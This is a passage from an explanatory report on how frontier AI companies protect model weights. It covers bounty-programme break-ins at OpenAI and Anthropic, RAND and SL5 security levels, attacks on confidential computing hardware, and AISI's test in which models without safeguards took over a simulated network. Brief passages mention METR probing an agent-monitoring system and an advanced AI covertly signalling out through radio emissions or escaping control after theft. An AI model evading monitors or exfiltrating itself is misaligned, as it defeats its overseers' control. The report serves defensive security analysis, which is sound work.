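The pull request is weaker evidence about tampering. It shows that an outsider could propose a change under an employee's name, but not that OpenAI would have accepted a harmful one. A reviewer or an automated test might have caught it. However, Hacktron controlled two accounts, and a two-person approval rule can fail against someone who controls two accounts, as it did at LiteLLM in October. OpenAI would need to know whether its approval rules could have failed this way, even though Hacktron's demonstration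 was harmless.

The break-in is evidence about the early part of an attack on the weights. Taking over employees' accounts can bring an intruder closer to the weights, which RAND would count as a success. It is uncertain how much further this intruder would have had to go to reach them. That depends on whether either employee could request access to the weights and on what a second approver would have seen.

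### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

Anthropic had a similar experience in October. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The agents found ways into the company's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached limited parts of those systems.

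Cathedral got in through commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies buy for administration and sales. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post's reporting, gives the fullest account of what Cathedral saw, including meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Some of the systems also held business contacts and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, the code of its AI systems or the weights.

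The 12 hours don't include an earlier failed attempt. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside tools. That failure is mildly encouraging about Anthropic's own software, though a single attempt is weak evidence. The outcome is less encouraging about Anthropic's suppliers, because an attacker can also get in through their software.

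Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disabled the software until the supplier had confirmed a fix, informed federal officials and found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. Anthropic had needed an outside tip to detect the contractors' access to Mythos Preview. Its claim about Cathedral covers only some of the activity, though, so the monitoring may have missed other actions. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of not disclosing everything it did.

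The two companies disagree about what the break-in means. Cathedral's draft report describes a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and didn't fully follow the rules of the bounty programme. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. Both have something to gain. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies, and Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public.

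The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the Washington Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, every company struggles with outside applications connected to internal systems, but Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

### From business systems to the weights

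Harjas cites such break-ins to argue that a state's hackers could easily steal the laboratories' secrets. This is hard to dispute for some secrets, because two small firms gained access to one company's code and the other's internal conversations, and a state has far more people, money and patience.

Some of those secrets may be very valuable. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other US officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. A mathematical discovery can fit in a short document. If someone discusses it in a chat channel, it is then in much the same kind of place that Cathedral reached. A company's rating for protecting terabytes of weights has little bearing on whether the discovery is safe there.

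The argument is weaker for the weights, because neither break-in tested the second approvals, network limits and caps on outgoing data that are supposed to protect them. Bounty hunters also stop once they have proved their point, while a thief would use the first success to prepare the next step. For example, salary records and internal chats could help a thief work out who has access to the weights and who might take a bribe. So the break-ins don't show that the weights were easy to reach, or that they were safe just because nobody touched them.

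The break-ins suggest that attackers need fewer people than RAND assumed in 2024. RAND's hypothetical criminal syndicate had ten people and several months, while Cathedral's agents took hours once they turned to the right target. If cheap agents can do the early work of such a team, a developer will face attacks of that quality from many more people, and a system that met SL3 two years ago might not meet it today.

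### Estimates by security specialists

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also judges the security of frontier AI companies to be broadly equivalent to SL3. It cites the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and a recent cluster of incidents at Anthropic, which it considers more concerning. The match with the Financial Times ratings is weaker evidence than it appears, because if RAND did work from outside, both judgements may rest on the same public reports and incidents and so miss the same problems.

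Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories. It told The Washington Times (2024) that some assessments of security issues were "totally untethered to reality". To protect its sources, the firm would not say which laboratory had which problem, so no company could answer the criticism, and readers couldn't tell whether it applied to all the laboratories or only the worst. The interviews also took place before Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

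A 2025 study found that the leading AI data centres were open to model theft and to cheap sabotage that could disable them for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Edouard Harris, one of the study's two authors, warned that companies might end up with dozens of sites that they could not upgrade to the necessary security level. Harris and his co-author thought that even sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were likely vulnerable.

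This kind of finding is more worrying than a stolen password because a flaw in a data centre's layout or equipment may remain for years, whereas OpenAI can cancel a password in minutes. The conclusion is stronger than the public evidence for it, though. TIME saw a redacted version of the study, while the full one circulated inside the White House.

A former insider had reached a similarly pessimistic view in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The speaker praises the people working on the problem but argues that the industry's security is not yet good enough. In 2022, the speaker recalls, Anthropic's security team was two part-time people. Anthropic has clearly put far more into security since then, so the speaker's experience is better evidence of how late the company started than of how secure it is now.

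### Reviews of models and scores for documents

Anthropic's outside reviewers have mostly examined what its models might do. METR's two reviews of the company's risk reports covered the automation of AI research and models that act against their developer's wishes, so they do not show whether a criminal could copy Claude's weights. METR has also questioned the method behind the reports, as Mowshowitz notes.

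METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents came closer to testing weight security, because an agent with broad permissions could steal weights and weak monitoring would make that easier. But METR was testing whether the system detects a misbehaving agent, and Anthropic could fix every weakness METR found without making its storage systems harder to break into.

The UK's AI Security Institute also focuses on models' abilities. In September, Kelly reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. This affects weight security indirectly, because a model that can break into well-defended networks needs stronger protection than one that can't. Outsiders can't judge how well a developer should guard a model without knowing what it can do.

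The public indices, such as those of AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, are based largely on published documents. Anthropic came first in the study of safety policies by Stelling and colleagues, but was in the same narrow range as OpenAI in the Financial Times ratings of actual security. The results are compatible because the study scored written commitments, not practice.

### Ranking the evidence

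The table ranks the findings by how much access the outsiders had and how directly they tested a company's defences, starting with the strongest.

| Finding | Access | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic, 2026 | Parts of the sales, HR and IT systems | Attack under a bounty programme, partly confirmed by Anthropic | Did not test the protection of weights |
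| Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, 2026 | Two employees' accounts and internal code | Attack under a bug-hunting programme | Did not show whether the accounts led to the weights |
| Ratings reported by the Financial Times, 2026 | None inside Anthropic, by its account | Comparison with RAND's levels | No published evidence or list of systems |
| Gladstone AI's findings, 2024 | Conversations with insiders | Interviews | Old, and names no company for any problem |
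| Estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Public information | Judgement from reported incidents | Treats the industry as one |
| Indices and policy scores | Published documents | Scoring against set criteria | Measure promises more than practice |

The assessments in the table with the strongest methods tested the systems least relevant to the security of model weights. The break-ins are good evidence that business software and employee accounts are weak points, but only the ratings are meant to assess whether a syndicate or a state could get the weights. For judging how secure Claude's weights are, the ratings probably deserve more attention than their place in the table suggests, though the level they assign should be treated as a rough estimate.

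The 2025 data centre study concerns the security of model weights more directly than either break-in does, but too little of its evidence is public to compare it with the others.

### What no outsider has published

As of early December 2026, no outsider had published a full assessment of how any frontier developer protects its model weights. The most direct test would be for an independent team to try to copy a harmless file out of the systems that hold a frontier model, but there was no public account of such a test. No one outside the companies had published a count of how many copies of the weights exist or how many people can access them.

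The evidence is also very uneven between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI attract most of the scrutiny, and the reported ratings cover only those two. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable public rating based on an inside examination. The lack of a rating for Google is especially important because Google also serves Claude through its cloud. If its data centres were less secure than Anthropic's own systems, a thief could try to steal Claude's weights there, and better security at Anthropic's offices and on its accounts would not prevent it.

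## Can a company protect its models from a state's intelligence services, and at what cost?

The ratings reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic about two levels below SL5, the only RAND level that addresses a state's top-priority operations. To reach SL5, a company would have to move its best models onto a network with no outside connection, house that network in buildings like those where intelligence agencies keep secrets, and investigate its staff far more closely. It would also need AI chips with security features that today's chips lack.

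### What SL4 and SL5 add to SL3

Crime syndicates usually work from a distance and dishonest employees usually work alone, but an intelligence service can hack a company from abroad while one of its agents works there. It can also tap cables, enter buildings and tamper with deliveries. SL4 and SL5 therefore keep the SL3 controls and rely much more on isolated networks, guarded buildings, vetted staff and trusted hardware.

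SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how far these measures go. At SL4, a company has to stop a state's standard operations, and it can do that by making the theft cost more than the state thinks it is worth. This works less well at SL5, where the budget can be a hundred times larger and the state badly wants the model.

The SL5 Standard, a preliminary draft by Thiergart and colleagues, is the most detailed public description of the top level. It proposes a hardware cap on outgoing data, and the table lists some of its other requirements.

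| Area | Examples of requirements | Attacks they should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; weights kept in inner areas that run only tested and signed code | Hacking from a distance |
| Buildings | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling; normally no windows; no wireless devices; interlocking double doors | Burglary, bugging, reading of stray signals |
| Staff | Background disclosures, interviews for sensitive posts, nobody alone in a guarded area | Recruited or planted employees |
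| Hardware | Chips that hide data from their own server, encrypted links between chips | Compromised servers, tapped cables |
| Supplies | Inspection of parts, screening of all outside data | Tampered chips, poisoned data |

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and a well-equipped listener can sometimes reconstruct data from them. Thiergart and colleagues want the racks that process the weights to reduce these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. They add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary the signals to communicate with the outside world.

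The staff rules are the most intrusive. Every post gets one of five sensitivity levels. Employees at the higher levels must report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and those at the top level must also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only people at the top level may enter a guarded area without an escort, and the company rechecks their backgrounds every 13 months.

### A standard that starts with the slow parts

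The draft SL5 Standard builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) counts more than 1,000 controls in the catalogue, grouped into 20 families. The draft uses 43 of them, from ten families, and describes what each would require of an AI developer. For example, the catalogue lets an organisation choose which actions need two people's approval. The draft applies this rule to the most sensitive models and their encryption keys, and requires at least one person from the top sensitivity level to take part in any operation on the weights.

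A company that adopted all 43 measures in the draft would still be well short of SL5. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions will add most of the controls that already apply to high-security government systems. Thiergart and colleagues started with the slow measures because a company can install monitoring software in weeks but can't quickly replace a building's walls or a chip's circuits. If a security feature takes three years to get from a chip designer's plans to a data centre, one needed in 2029 has to be planned in 2026.

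The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit project behind the draft, wants companies to have the option of working at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but doesn't ask them to do so now. They should be able to switch within six months of deciding to. The group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. This would let a company build the facilities early and put off the burdensome working rules until it had a model that justified them.

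But free models trail the frontier by four months on average, which is less than six. If a company waited until it had a dangerous model, free models would, on average, catch up before it finished switching. To switch in time, it would have to decide before the model existed, based on a forecast.

If current forecasts of AI progress are right, companies have little time to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might build its successors on its own within one to two years. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

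The draft focuses mainly on models that can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to earn more and more from using such models internally and less from selling access to them. That matters because the public can't reach anything on the SL5 network, so a company couldn't sell online access to a model while keeping it at SL5. It might train a weaker model for customers. If it also put the SL5 model's weights on an ordinary server, a thief would target that server instead.

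### How a chip can hide the weights from its own server

Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs, by decrypting them only inside hardware that the rest of the server can't read.

An AI chip sits in a server with an ordinary main processor, which loads programs and moves data. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want, the main processor would handle only encrypted data:

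1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the AI chip, where the server's software can't read it.
2. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, and it records a hash of what it has loaded.
3. The developer's key service sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hashes.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list.
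5. If everything matches, the service sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the chip.
6. The chip shuts the server out of part of its memory, decrypts the weights there, and encrypts its results before the server handles them again.

Specialists call the exchange with the key service remote attestation. It lets a developer in San Francisco check a chip in somebody else's data centre without trusting the people who run it. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the chips also have to check one another and encrypt the data they send each other.

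Attestation identifies the software on the chip but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the developer has approved a program with a flaw that leaks the weights, the program will still pass the check.

### What today's chips leave open

Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, but according to Thiergart and colleagues, both the isolation of their memory and the checks on their code depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. Someone who breaks into that area can undermine these protections without attacking the AI chip directly.

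Chip makers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, so a chip can work as promised and still fail to stop an attacker who opens the server.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers showed how much this exclusion matters by publishing three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. Each involved fitting a device between the processor and its memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000. TEE.fail also extracted keys used in attestation, which allowed an unprotected machine to pass as a protected one. This undermined Nvidia's confidential computing too, because that relies on the main processor.

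These attacks require physical access to the machine, so they are a smaller danger in a developer's own guarded building than on rented machines, where the developer relies on the host's guards and locks.

Another weakness is that approved programs can leak the weights when run in combination. One program might copy a block of data and another might add two blocks together, both harmless by themselves. A compromised server could run many such programs in an order that gradually moves the weights into the output, and current chips can't prevent this. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip checks the order of its tasks and doesn't have to trust the main processor. A developer could also combine small operations into larger ones and verify that those don't leak. That would need no help from the chip maker, but it would make the developer's software more complicated.

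### Hardware that never releases the weights

Banks keep important keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that can use a key to sign a message but have no command for reading the key out. A secure weight module would work the same way for an AI model. The developer would load the encrypted weights once, and after that the module would only accept prompts and return answers. If somebody opened the case, the module would erase the keys needed to decrypt the weights.

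The main difficulty is size. A bank's module protects keys that are often only a few hundred bytes long, but a weight module would have to hold terabytes and run a frontier model, so it might need to be one or more sealed racks. Such equipment produces a lot of heat and its parts fail, and every repair would break the seal.

Such a module would suit a finished model better than one in development, because training changes the weights constantly and some safety research requires reading them. The module also wouldn't prevent distillation, since customers would still get the model's answers.

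For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and secure weight modules came eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, where a shared library of security tools and guidance came first. The specialists may have thought the hardware was valuable but slow and expensive to develop, which would fit the years of lead time in the SL5 draft.

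### How AI lowers the cost of an attack

RAND defined its attacker classes by people, time and money, and AI agents can now replace some of each. The best evidence is a test the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December 2026. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that, unlike AISI's earlier test network, this one had no deliberately planted way in.

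Each model started with a machine that could reach the network but had no login for its systems. It had to gain administrative control over the company's research systems without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

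*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. All twelve runs succeeded, so the true success rate for this network under these conditions is at least about 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The conditions were favourable to the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

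- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to attacks.
- A Windows feature that protects stored login secrets was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

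On the other hand, AISI noted that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

RAND's amateur attacker, with a budget of $1,000, could pay for five attempts at $168 each. But the attacker would first need a model without safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't offer to the public. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra could weaken its safeguards with further training and run a model close to the one AISI tested. One theft could therefore make later thefts from any company cheaper.

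The test has limited bearing on SL5. Zero Energy's network has no cloud services, as would be true of an isolated SL5 network, though Zorz notes that this is unusual for a company today. However, the models started with a machine that could already reach the network, while a spy would have to get one into a guarded building. The result is a warning about what could happen after an intruder gets inside, but it doesn't show that isolation fails.

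Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 percent of "Hard" challenges in tests on real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so the best human specialists may still be able to do things these models can't.

AI probably helps an intelligence service most by freeing its specialists from routine work. RAND estimated that a top cyber power can mount more than a hundred standard operations a year. If AI agents did half the work, the same staff could mount about twice as many.

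Most of the AI-assisted attacks that authorities have described so far use familiar methods. The NCSC reported a marked rise in these attacks between September and November but found no attackers exploiting new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Companies now have less time to find old accounts they have left active before attackers do.

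### How AI helps the defenders

A model that can break into a network can also help the network's owner find weak points before an attacker does. Meserole told Congress that AI systems can act as "friendly attackers", then write and test the repairs. They can sort through more alerts than a security team could read, and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. In July, AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. Such a search might catch a problem like the faulty router in Zero Energy.

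There are signs that AI is helping people fix software flaws at a large scale. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He still expected more incidents, because AI also makes it easier to exploit flaws that organisations have tolerated for years.

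In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a server, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong machine could stop a training run that costs millions, so people have to approve its more drastic actions.

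Frontier developers are better placed than most defenders because they can use their newest model to search their own systems before anyone outside has it. They could even run the model on an isolated network to do this. The advantage lasts only until rivals catch up or someone steals the model.

### What a company would give up

There seems to be no public estimate of what SL5 would cost. A company can get quotes for shielded rooms and guards, but slower research and lost sales would probably cost more and are much harder to predict.

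Under the draft, researchers could no longer write and run code interactively on machines that hold the weights, because every program there would need testing and a signature first. Thiergart and colleagues soften this by allowing quicker experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, including ones that AI models write and run in confined environments. But a researcher who wanted to study the weights directly would still have to wait. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the companies' security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development, a goal that is hard to reconcile with these rules.

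Suppose SL5 slowed a company's research by 10 percent, losing it about five weeks of progress a year, and a theft would let a rival make up a four-month gap, or about 17 weeks. Judged by the company's lead alone, SL5 would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of such a theft by at least about 30 percentage points a year. If the slowdown were 2 percent, a reduction of about 6 points would be enough. Whether SL5 is worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on how much it would slow research, which nobody can measure before a company has tried it.

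Opponents can also argue that open models make this much protection pointless. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On this view, a company would completely change how it works to delay criminals and rival states by less than a year.

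The argument is strong for models that a company already sells, but much weaker for a model that automates AI research and is never released, because the comparison covers only released models. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A spy who gains lasting access can also take each new model as it appears, so the benefit of the theft doesn't end after four months.

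The case for SL5 also rests on harm to people outside the company. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists terrorists using a stolen model to make a biological weapon, and a state using one for surveillance and military power until nobody can remove its government. A thief might also let a stolen model improve itself without adequate controls, then lose control of it. No one has good estimates of how likely these harms are. But a company that compares five lost weeks with 17 leaves them out, so it will tend to spend less on security than everyone else would want.

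Supporters' best argument for starting now is that a company can't buy a shielded facility at short notice at any price, while one that builds a facility it never needs has wasted some money. This is a much stronger reason to prepare for SL5 than to work under the full rules today, since preparation doesn't slow research. The risk of preparing early is that a building or chip designed in 2026 may not suit the models of 2029.

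### The doubt that any company could hold out

Even a company that did all this might fail against a determined state. RAND says only that SL5 could plausibly thwart such an operation, and parts of the draft depend on methods that don't exist yet. For instance, Thiergart and colleagues want developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on AI models, but concede the best current methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers. They also don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

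Staff are probably the weakest point. The draft's background form imitates the one US officials fill in for a security clearance, but a company can check the answers only against sources private employers can legally use. It can't ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff after hiring them. The company would also certify its own buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that gives meaningful assurance.

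A company's defences can be useful even if a state could still get past them. An isolated network forces a state to recruit an employee or get equipment into the building, which takes longer than hacking from abroad and exposes its agents to arrest. Even a very capable state can run only a limited number of these operations, so it may choose an easier target.

### The case for government help

A government could supply several things a company can't buy. Thiergart and colleagues mention security clearances, encryption devices that only the government and its contractors may use, and a US programme of trusted chip suppliers. Gekker and colleagues add classified warnings about planned attacks and public money for security measures no single company could justify commercially. The public money would address harm to outsiders, which a company leaves out when deciding what to spend on security.

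The surveyed specialists ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance, above every technical measure. The US government could threaten sanctions, prosecutions or retaliation against a state that steals or sabotages AI models, while a company has little power to punish one. But deterrence works only if investigators can identify the thief, and they may never be able to if a state runs the stolen model in secret.

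Government methods don't guarantee security either. The US National Security Agency had cleared staff and guarded buildings when Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large number of its classified documents in 2013. Three years later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. If one of the world's most capable intelligence services could lose its secrets, an AI company with the same protections could too.

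Government help would also make the company more dependent on the government. Officials who vet staff could influence whom it hires, and a clearance system based on citizenship would exclude many of the foreign researchers it relies on. If the government later wanted the weights, the company would find it harder to refuse, and reaching SL5 with the government's help would not necessarily protect the company against that government.
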